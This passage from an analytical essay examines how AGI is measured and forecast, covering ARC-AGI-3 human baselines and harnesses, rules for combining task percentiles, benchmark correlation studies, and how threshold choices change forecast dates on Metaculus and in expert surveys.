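Whether such help is fair depends on what the human testers had. ARC Prize's testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, but they could remember their reasoning between moves. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning therefore gives people an advantage, and keeping the reasoning makes the conditions more similar. Storing every past image gives the model an advantage, since a person can't replay an earlier level frame by frame. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run programs, but warned that those results measure the model and its tools together, under conditions unlike the human tests.

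ARC Prize has a good reason to keep a plain harness. People who design an elaborate one may build their own understanding of the games into it, so that the score partly measures the designers' intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built around Claude Opus 4.6 using a few public games. With it, the model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The foundation also excludes the public games from its official scores because they are easier and anyone can design software around them.

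This objection is weaker against Astra's 99.9 per cent, because the games were private and the Provider Adapter uses general features that OpenAI offers to any developer. Han and colleagues tested only on public ARC-AGI-3 games, but their harness also helped Sol on other sets of games and visual puzzles, which suggests that it did more than encode the answers to one test. The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing models from rival companies, while 99.9 tells a customer more about what OpenAI's product can do on such games. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems for this reason, though they concede that it's a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

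### What 100 per cent means for people

The human side of the ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on definitions. ARC Prize describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one. Most games were tried by about ten members of the public. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the public games ranging from two successes in 14 attempts to ten in ten. Across all 25 games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

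ARC Prize first set the baseline for each level at the second-best player's number of moves. It later switched to the median among players who completed the level, because one lucky player could distort the old standard. The median excludes people who gave up, so a score of 100 per cent doesn't represent the average tester.

Suppose ten people try a level. Five finish, in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 moves, and the others give up. An AI system finishes in 30. It scores (25/30)², or 69 per cent, when compared with the second-best player, and 100 per cent when compared with the median finisher. It also equals or beats three of the finishers and all five who gave up, which puts it at the 80th percentile of the people who tried.

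OpenAI estimates from the gameplay records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. The baseline is thus another composite, since it uses a typical finisher at each level and different people finish different levels. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a "best first-run playthrough" that combines the fewest moves anyone made on each level, even if different people made them.

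momom2, a critic on an online forum, calls the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and less than 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a desired result. The criticism of the headline is fair, because most readers would assume that typical people could finish the games. But the gap in early 2026 was real. Even if people did much worse on the harder private games than on the public ones, they would have been far ahead of a model that scored 0.5 per cent.

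The same strict baseline makes Astra's later result more impressive. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the median finisher on 96 per cent of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described this on OpenAI's launch page as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Astra went well past parity if the standard is the average tester.

Counting moves leaves out other differences between the human and AI tests. Testers had about 20 minutes for each game, while the AI could think between moves for as long as its budget allowed. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they solved it. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so some people may have lost interest before reaching the limit of their ability. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through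 the games with little effort, but a larger reward might still have produced a higher human baseline.

### What a sound human baseline needs

Many tests of AI agents have no human baseline, and published baselines often leave out details needed to interpret them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks testers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Testers should also describe what resources people could use and how their test differed from the AI's. They should explain why if they summarise human and AI results differently, or why a human baseline would be inappropriate or impractical if they don't have one. The bar exam claim would have failed the requirement to describe the participants, since OpenAI did not identify its comparison group.

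Even a basic description of the participants can be hard to find. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, about an earlier ARC test, notes that ARC Prize appeared to describe its testers elsewhere as "STEM Professionals". Scientists and engineers would set a different standard from the general public, especially on abstract puzzles.

Testers also need to decide whether people may use AI. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems can build and improve AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and help from Claude Opus 4.8. On most tasks, the AI system did worse than the better of the two human attempts. An employer deciding whether to replace staff would find this comparison useful, because the staff could use AI as well. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI matches human thinking, because the human results partly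 reflect the AI's help. As more people rely on AI at work, testers will probably find it harder to recruit professionals who are used to working without it.

A baseline is also unreliable if people disagree about the right answers. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 models that convert text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, and people ranked fourth overall. The models' scores differed significantly from the human scores on 14 of 26 tasks, often where the human annotators disagreed. The paper suggests that some apparently superhuman scores came from models fitting quirks in the data. A tester should therefore report how often people agree before treating a higher score as better work.

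Finally, estimating a percentile accurately requires enough people. If a system outscores five of ten people, its true percentile could plausibly be anywhere from the 19th to the 81st. If it outscores 200 of 400, the range narrows to about the 45th to the 55th. High percentiles require even larger samples, because a random sample of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from the top 1 per cent. If only one adult in 200 has a skill, a random sample of 1,000 adults will include about five who have it, so measuring a percentile among skilled adults requires recruiting them separately for each task.

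## How results on many tasks are combined into one verdict

After choosing the tasks and measuring how well people do them, an examiner still has to combine the results into one verdict. Suppose she compares two AI systems with skilled adults on ten tasks. System A is at the 99th percentile on seven of them and the 20th on the other three. System B is at the 60th percentile on all ten.

| Combining rule | System A | System B |
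|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75.3 | 60 |
| Median | 99 | 60 |
| Minimum | 20 | 60 |
| DeepMind level, if half the tasks must reach it | Exceptional | Competent |
| DeepMind level, if nine in ten must reach it | Emerging | Competent |

A is ahead on the mean and the median, and B is ahead on the minimum. On DeepMind's scale, A is Exceptional if the required share of tasks is 70 per cent or less, and Emerging if it is higher. Raising the required share slightly above 70 per cent therefore drops A by three levels, skipping Expert and Competent. Morris and colleagues mention a 90 per cent rule as an example but hesitate to adopt it.

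The best rule depends on what the system is for. An office that can give A the seven tasks it does well and leave the other three to people would probably prefer A. A client who needs all ten done without supervision would be safer with B. Someone testing for a dangerous skill such as hacking might look only at the highest result. A developer could sell the two systems as one product that sends each task to the one that does it better. That product would have a mean of 87.3 and a minimum of 60, although neither system had improved.

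### A threshold as one point on a curve

A fuller account of a system would give, for each human percentile, the share of tasks on which the system performs at least that well. On a graph, these shares form a curve that starts at 100 per cent and falls as the percentile rises.

| Standard | Share of tasks on which A reaches it | Share on which B reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 100% | 100% |
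| 50th percentile | 70% | 100% |
| 60th percentile | 70% | 100% |
| 90th percentile | 70% | 0% |
| 99th percentile | 70% | 0% |

A threshold is a single point on this graph, and a system passes if its curve is at or above that point. If AGI means reaching the 50th percentile on 90 per cent of tasks, B passes and A fails, but the results reverse if it means reaching the 90th percentile on half the tasks.

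The curve also gives the results of the other rules. The minimum is the highest percentile at which the curve is still at 100 per cent, and the median is roughly where it falls below 50 per cent. The mean is the area under the curve, which for A is 20 × 100% + 79 × 70% = 75.3.

The choice of rule matters here because the two curves cross. If A improved from the 20th to the 60th percentile on its three weak tasks, its curve would never be below B's, and A would do at least as well as B under every rule in the first table. Disputes about combining rules may therefore fade without being settled as AI systems improve on their weakest tasks.

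The curve doesn't show which tasks a system fails. It would look the same whether A's three weak tasks were minor or included learning a new skill. If some tasks matter more than others, the examiner can plot the tasks' share of the total weight instead of their number, but she would still need the profile to see which ones are weak.

### Why percentiles make poor averages

A percentile is a rank, so equal steps in percentile can represent very different steps in skill. Suppose people's skill at a task follows a bell curve. A system that moves from the 50th percentile to the 60th has improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A system that moves from the 89th to the 99th has improved by 1.1 standard deviations, more than four times as much. An average of percentiles counts both improvements as ten points.

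Two systems can rank in one order when their percentiles are averaged and in the opposite order when standard deviations are used. Suppose one system is at the 99th percentile on one task and the 20th on another, while a second system is at the 60th on both. The first has the lower mean percentile, 59.5 against 60, but it averages 0.74 standard deviations above the median person, compared with 0.25 for the second.

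Standard deviations are also an imperfect scale, because skill may not follow a bell curve and equal gains in skill may not be equally useful. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that an autopilot may be useless without the last fraction of a per cent of reliability. Even a low success rate at scientific breakthroughs, however, might be transformative. A formula can convert both kinds of score into usefulness only if someone decides what the results are for.

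DeepMind's rule, which requires a system to reach a threshold on a certain share of tasks, avoids part of this problem. It depends only on whether each result is above or below the threshold, so the size of the steps between percentiles doesn't matter as it would in an average. The rule still treats the 50th percentile in translation as equivalent to the 50th in bookkeeping, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare the system with typical practitioners of each.

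Percentiles also don't separate systems that are better than everyone. If one system multiplies slightly faster than the quickest person and another multiplies a million times faster, both are at the 100th percentile. The same happens with tasks that nobody can do. Morris and colleagues imagine systems that decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. Since every person would score zero, even a system that succeeded occasionally would outrank everyone.

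### Means that penalise weak abilities

An ordinary mean lets a system make up for a complete failure in one ability with strength in others. *A Definition of AGI* averages ten ability scores this way to get totals of 27 for GPT-4 and 57 for GPT-5. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero if any score is zero. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, so their geometric means would be zero, as would their lowest scores. A verdict based on either measure would reflect that weakness but hide all of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.

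Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes using a whole family of means instead of choosing one. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the family is

*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and the result approaches the minimum. Fourati's summary score is the average of *M*ₚ for *p* between −1 and 1. His figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are below, along with the same calculation for System A, which treats its percentiles as ordinary scores for illustration.

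| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | System A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 27 | 58 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 69 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 | 61 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Average over the range | 7 | 24 | 61 |

(GPT-5 has 58 here because Fourati used an earlier total.) System B would score 60 in every row, so A is ahead at the top of the table and behind at the bottom. A wins by one point on the summary score. If Fourati had averaged from 0 to −2 instead, A would lose, with about 46 to B's 60. So even with an average over many rules, someone still has to choose which rules to include.

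GPT-5's geometric mean is strictly zero, because a single zero score makes the whole mean zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing each zero with a floor of one-millionth of full marks. The result depends heavily on that floor. With the published scores that total 57, a floor of one-millionth gives about 15, one-billionth gives 8, and one-hundredth gives 39. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory storage precisely enough to choose between these floors.

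Fourati penalises weak abilities on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. In people, reasoning relies on working memory, and learning relies on long-term memory. He argues that a system that fails completely at one ability can't be general, whatever its average score. He also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. On the published scores, this would raise the ordinary mean from 57 to 60 and the strict geometric mean from 0 to 54. The second increase seems too large for a modest improvement, although a system that remembered something between sessions might well be much more useful than one that remembered nothing.

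As further support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's summary score of 24 is closer than 58 to its results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18 per cent for the Pro version and 10 per cent for another version. GPT-4's score of 7 is similarly close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence because a model's percentage on a test depends on how many easy questions the designers include, so a few more easy puzzles could have removed the match.

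Multiplying these scores has two further problems. A zero in *A Definition of AGI* often means that a model missed a pass mark, so the geometric mean may treat a near miss as a total lack of ability. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati finds that this falls to 19 per cent when he takes the weighted geometric mean of its five components, because one of them is zero. The same method lowers its hearing score from 60 per cent to about 1. Many intelligent people who can't judge a melody would score almost as low under a rule this strict if the tester listed musical judgement as a separate ability.

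### Whether AI abilities share a common factor

A single number would be easier to justify if AI abilities were correlated. Human abilities are, to a considerable extent, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, explained the correlation. Researchers often look for such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In people, this first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

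In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applies this method to AI models. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though 58 per cent of the possible scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

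| Models | Benchmarks | Variation due to the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 19 models with complete results | 5 | 90% |
| The same models, after removing the effect of release date | 5 | 77% |
| 7 models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 5 | 92% |
| 7 models from April to September 2024 | 5 | 77% |
| 4 models from September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The 90 per cent figure is inflated because newer models are better at almost everything. Height and vocabulary would correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen in the same way, because both increase with age. Krakauer therefore removes the part of each score that release date predicts, and the first component still accounts for 77 per cent. This is fairly strong evidence that something besides release date links the scores. It could be a common ability, but the models also share much of their training data, and their developers work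 to improve the same benchmark scores.

The "fall" in the title is less certain. Krakauer thinks the common factor weakened after early 2024 because developers began to specialise and to give models different reasoning methods and tools. But the drop from 92 to 77 per cent is between two groups of seven models, and the 64 per cent figure comes from four models. He also shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. The results supported only one factor in every group except the last, which was too small to test.

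Krakauer also reports that after he removes the common factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative. He interprets this as a set of trade-offs, in which models gain in coding, say, at the expense of knowledge. However, removing the factor tends to create negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation will be −0.25 even without any trade-offs, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The correlations that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests some narrower abilities beneath the general one.

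Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in how benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, rising to 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and falling to 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some pairs have only five models in common, and benchmarks that include both very old and very new models tend to show higher correlations.

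The first component accounts for less of the variation in scores when the tests are more varied. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which fills in missing scores with estimates, it accounts for about half. A second, borderline component separates models good at operating computers and completing multi-step tasks from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so the component may reflect one company's priorities.

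The same analysis offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much alike in both. The difference matters for any claim of generality because in a deep world, good results on a sample of tasks would be evidence about untested tasks, whereas in a contingent world they would be evidence mainly about tasks that developers had worked on. The Claude component slightly favours the contingent explanation, as does developers' spending on training data for particular industries. A better test would be whether models' general scores predict their results on some unusual task, but outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training.

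### A capability scale without people

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, it is reasonable to rank them on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this using 41 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of them, so Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one. A model gets a higher index if it does better on harder benchmarks. A logistic curve then links the index to the score a model should get on each benchmark:

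expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's index, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an index of 140 should score 50 per cent, one at 150 should score 73 per cent, and one at 160 should score 88 per cent. If the steepness were 0.3, the model at 150 would score 95 per cent, and the benchmark would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

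Harder benchmarks can extend the index beyond the best human's performance, so it can track progress among systems that all outperform people. But Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number", and the value doesn't show what share of people a model would beat. Adding people to the scale would be complicated because no single ordering of tasks from easy to hard would fit both people and models. Most adults find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions almost impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

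For the same reason, a strong common factor among models would not show that any of them compares equally well with people on every task. Suppose three successive models are at the 60th, 70th and 80th percentiles in translation and at the 10th, 20th and 30th in bookkeeping. The two skills are perfectly correlated, so one number is enough to rank the models, but each model is 50 percentile points lower in bookkeeping than in translation. The correlations that Krakauer and Epoch AI report therefore support a single scale for comparing models with one another, but not a single verdict on whether a model has reached human level.

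### Measuring jaggedness

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that psychological tests are designed on the assumption that the test taker belongs to a population of human adults. This makes them an unreliable guide to gaps in an AI system's abilities. An employer who knows that an applicant writes clear reports can usually assume that she will remember yesterday's meeting, but can't assume the same of an AI system with uneven abilities.

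Whether AI became more or less jagged between 2023 and 2025 depends on whether the measure adjusts for overall improvement. One simple measure of jaggedness is the standard deviation of a system's scores across abilities. For the ten scores in *A Definition of AGI*, it rose from 27 percentage points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 was more jagged by this measure. But GPT-5's mean score was about twice as high, so the standard deviation fell from roughly equal to the mean to just over half of it. Fourati's scores follow the same pattern. The gap between the ordinary mean and his summary score grew from 20 points to 34, but the summary score rose from about a quarter of the mean to about two-fifths.

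Performance can also be uneven within a single task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, in which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to a nearly identical one. Small changes in wording or format can cause such errors. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar.

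None of the combining rules shows whether a system's failures are predictable, because each rule starts with one result per task. Suppose two systems both complete 90 per cent of tax returns correctly. One fails on every return that includes foreign income, so an accountant can do those herself and trust the rest. The other fails on one return in ten with no visible pattern, so she has to check them all and saves little time. A tester could tell the systems apart by giving each one several slightly altered versions of the same return and reporting how often a correct answer became wrong.

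## How the choice of threshold changes forecasts

Forecasting sites and survey teams ask when a definite event will happen, because nobody can later check a forecast that AI will merely keep improving unevenly. They also publish resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The writer of an AGI question must therefore choose, years in advance, the tasks, the people to compare AI with, the conditions and the rule for combining results. Careful writers may choose differently, and the forecast dates they collect can then differ by decades.

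### What the main forecasts require

Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit predictions, has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked about the weaker system. The original criteria, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, require one unified system that can do four things:

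- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

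The author thought a typical college-educated person could easily do all four tasks, but by definition three-quarters of the students who take an exam score below the 75th percentile.

The question about the first general system is harder, though only "at least some humans" need to be able to meet its criteria, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to identify it as a machine and can send text, images and audio. A summary on another Manifold page lists three more requirements: high marks on exam questions from many subjects, 90 per cent on a set of programming problems at the first attempt, and assembling a model car from the instructions. Assembling the car is physical work, which most definitions of AGI leave out.

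In late October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so at least a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have stopped updating their predictions. But a past date could still be right, because the original rules date the event from the first public description of the system, even if people decide only later that it qualifies.

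The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, along with superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when that would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. People who quote "2050" usually leave out the condition that agreement is reached. Combining the two answers gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so even odds would come in the late 2050s.

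AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. AI Impacts published the latest edition of the survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

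| Forecast | What AI must do | Conditions | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests | One unified system, publicly announced | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass four harder tests, one of them physical | One unified system, publicly announced | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks | On sale; costs at most five times as much as human labour; most of the panel agrees; happens before 2100 | 2050, if it happens |
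| AI Impacts, all tasks | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Possible, even if nobody adopts it; science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Possible, even if nobody adopts it | 2098 |

The institute's criteria compare AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers start to use AI. However, a footnote to the same results describes the standard as "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder to reach than the 90th percentile.

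The AI Futures Project's timelines model uses the five thresholds described earlier instead of a single AGI threshold. Todd gives about a 25 per cent chance that AI able to automate AI research, roughly equivalent to the project's Superhuman AI Researcher, will arrive before 2029.

### Why dates from different panels are hard to compare

The forecasts in the table come from different people as well as different definitions, so the gaps between them don't show how much each definition alone delays AGI. AI Impacts' date is eight years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's, although its standard is harder on most points and should therefore give a later date. It includes physical work, requires machines to do every task instead of 90 per cent of them, and requires them to be cheaper than people instead of allowing five times the cost.

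The most likely explanation for this difference is that AI researchers and the institute's mixed panel have different expectations. The institute's standard is also harder in a few ways, since it specifies strong professionals and a product on sale. Newer information does not explain the difference, because the AI Impacts answers are older and forecasts have mostly been getting earlier. The AI Impacts survey also had a response rate of only 10 per cent, and AI Impacts thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies.

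Even forecasts on one site can conflict. On Metaculus, the median date for weakly general AI is September 2027, and forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after that milestone. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system, which must be able to assemble a model car. This comparison is rough, because medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

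People can also misstate a forecast's definition when they repeat it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes AI Impacts' standard as doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey's actual standard was far harder to meet, since it required doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. The review's description would therefore make the survey's date look much more pessimistic about AI progress than it was.

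Researchers who are given the same short definition of AGI may still disagree about whether it already exists. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and gave them all the same definition of AGI, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In this small sample, about 22 per cent said that AGI already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years.

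80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecasts, found that every group had moved its dates earlier and that none seemed especially reliable. Isolating the threshold's effect therefore requires comparing the same forecasters' dates under different thresholds.

### The same forecasters, different questions

In the winter of 2022–23, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed people who had just taken part in its tournament on catastrophic risks. Hadshar and the institute report that 78 superforecasters answered two questions about 2070. Their median probability was 13 per cent for AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. It was 3.8 per cent for "transformative AI", defined as world output rising more than 15 per cent above its previous peak in one year. The experts' medians were 25 per cent for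 AGI and 16 per cent for transformative AI.

Changing the threshold from what AI can do to how fast the economy grows cut the superforecasters' probability by more than two-thirds. They apparently thought AGI could easily arrive without explosive growth, contrary to the case for a single threshold. Their answers are dated, since ChatGPT came out during the survey. But later events can't explain the difference, because the same people answered both questions in one survey.

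Forecasts were also higher under an easier standard. During the tournament, some of these superforecasters had estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by a given year. Their median was 21 per cent by 2050, compared with the whole group's 13 per cent for AGI by 2070.

The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80 per cent success, and that AGI would arrive in 2050 if it came at all. Someone who regarded a full day of skilled programming as a sign of AGI could therefore report that the panel expected AGI within four years, although under the panel's own definition it was more than twenty years away.

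The largest difference comes from AI Impacts, which randomly assigned respondents to estimate either when machines would be able to do all tasks or when machines would be able to do all occupations. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had similar opinions.

| Year of answers | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
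|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Different thresholds can't easily explain these gaps. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest answers it is more than half a century later.

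Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they overlooked when asked about "every task". They may also have thought of physical work only when considering occupations, or pictured employers replacing people, although the question was only about what would be possible.

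Respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs as among the last to be automated. This may be because AI researchers know the difficulties of their own work best. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking about the same jobs before the question about tasks and seeing whether the forecast date changed.

Forecasts also depend on how the question asks for dates. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and half gave its probability by a given year. The 50 per cent date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. AI Impacts gave the two versions equal weight to get 2047. Before combining answers, it fits a curve to each person's three estimates. Adamczewski (2024) says in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this step requires judgement. He also proposes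 combining the answers about tasks and occupations. That would be better than reporting only the earlier date, but an average of two inconsistent answers is not necessarily closer to the truth.

The downward trend is more informative than any one of these dates. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for machines that could do every task fell from 45 years to 18, a drop much larger than the eight years that had passed. This doesn't fit the old suspicion that experts always place AGI the same distance ahead.

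### Forecasting a curve instead of a date

A forecaster can avoid choosing one threshold by estimating when AI will be able to do each of several shares of tasks. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff does this for shares ranging from 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. Readers can then use the same forecast whether they define AGI as AI that can do half of all tasks or nearly all of them.

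The shape of the curve determines how much the disagreement over the threshold matters. The table shows three imaginary forecasts that all reach 20 per cent of tasks at the start of 2030. On the steep curve, AI gains 20 percentage points a year, and on the shallow one it gains two. On the curve with a long tail, AI learns to do half the remaining tasks every two years.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Steep | Shallow | Long tail |
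|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 60% | 2032 | 2050 | 2032 |
| 80% | 2033 | 2060 | 2034 |
| 99% | 2033 | 2069 | 2042 |
| 100% | 2034 | 2070 | Never |

If progress is linear, the gap between two forecast dates is the difference between the thresholds divided by the yearly gain. Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 per cent delays the forecast date of AGI by one year if the yearly gain is 20 percentage points, and by ten years if it is 2. Two people who both expect the faster rate could stop arguing about the definition, since they would need to prepare for nearly the same date either way.

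On the long-tail curve, AI reaches 80 per cent only two years after 60 per cent, but it never gets from 99 to 100 per cent. Standards that require AI to do "every" task or occupation are therefore especially fragile. They use the minimum as their combining rule, so the date depends on whichever task or occupation takes AI longest. A forecast of 2098 for all occupations might mean that AI will do little work until the 2090s, or that it will do nearly everything by 2040 and take decades to master the last few jobs. The date alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which would require very different government policies.

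*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about how AI ability improves. The researchers collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks. They mostly found "rising tides", meaning steady improvement across many tasks, rather than "crashing waves", meaning sudden jumps on a narrow set. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

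Success rates are rising by about eight points a year, so raising the required rate from 70 to 90 per cent would delay the forecast date by around two and a half years at that pace. If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most text-based tasks by 2030. But success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", a much lower standard than the 90th-percentile professional, and the study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt. It suggests a fairly smooth rise for part of office work and gives little information about the tail.

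A curve showing the share of tasks AI will be able to do over time still requires a weighted list of tasks, but people no longer have to agree on a single share as the threshold. AI Impacts could easily collect such a curve by asking each respondent for the years when AI will be able to do 20, 50, 90 and 100 per cent of tasks.

### Standards that are too easy or too hard

A system can meet a forecasting question's criteria without having the effects that made the question interesting. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI had improved at mathematics faster than these forecasters expected, but a year later the best system could complete only about 16 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote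 Labor Index.

The page for one Manifold market about AGI lists similar examples, such as grandmaster-level chess and explaining jokes, which people once thought would require general intelligence. To avoid a "yes" on a technicality, the market's creator chose a standard closer to employment: an AI that a company could hire as a remote worker, and that would often make more sense to hire than a person. The creator then had to explain what would happen if the AI was slow, expensive or unavailable to the public, and asked people not to trade until the rules were clearer.

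Metaculus's harder question may have the same weakness. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a few traders put a 76 per cent chance on the Metaculus question resolving because of an AI that the market's creator would not call AGI. So few opinions are weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable because none of the question's four tests requires the system to do a job.

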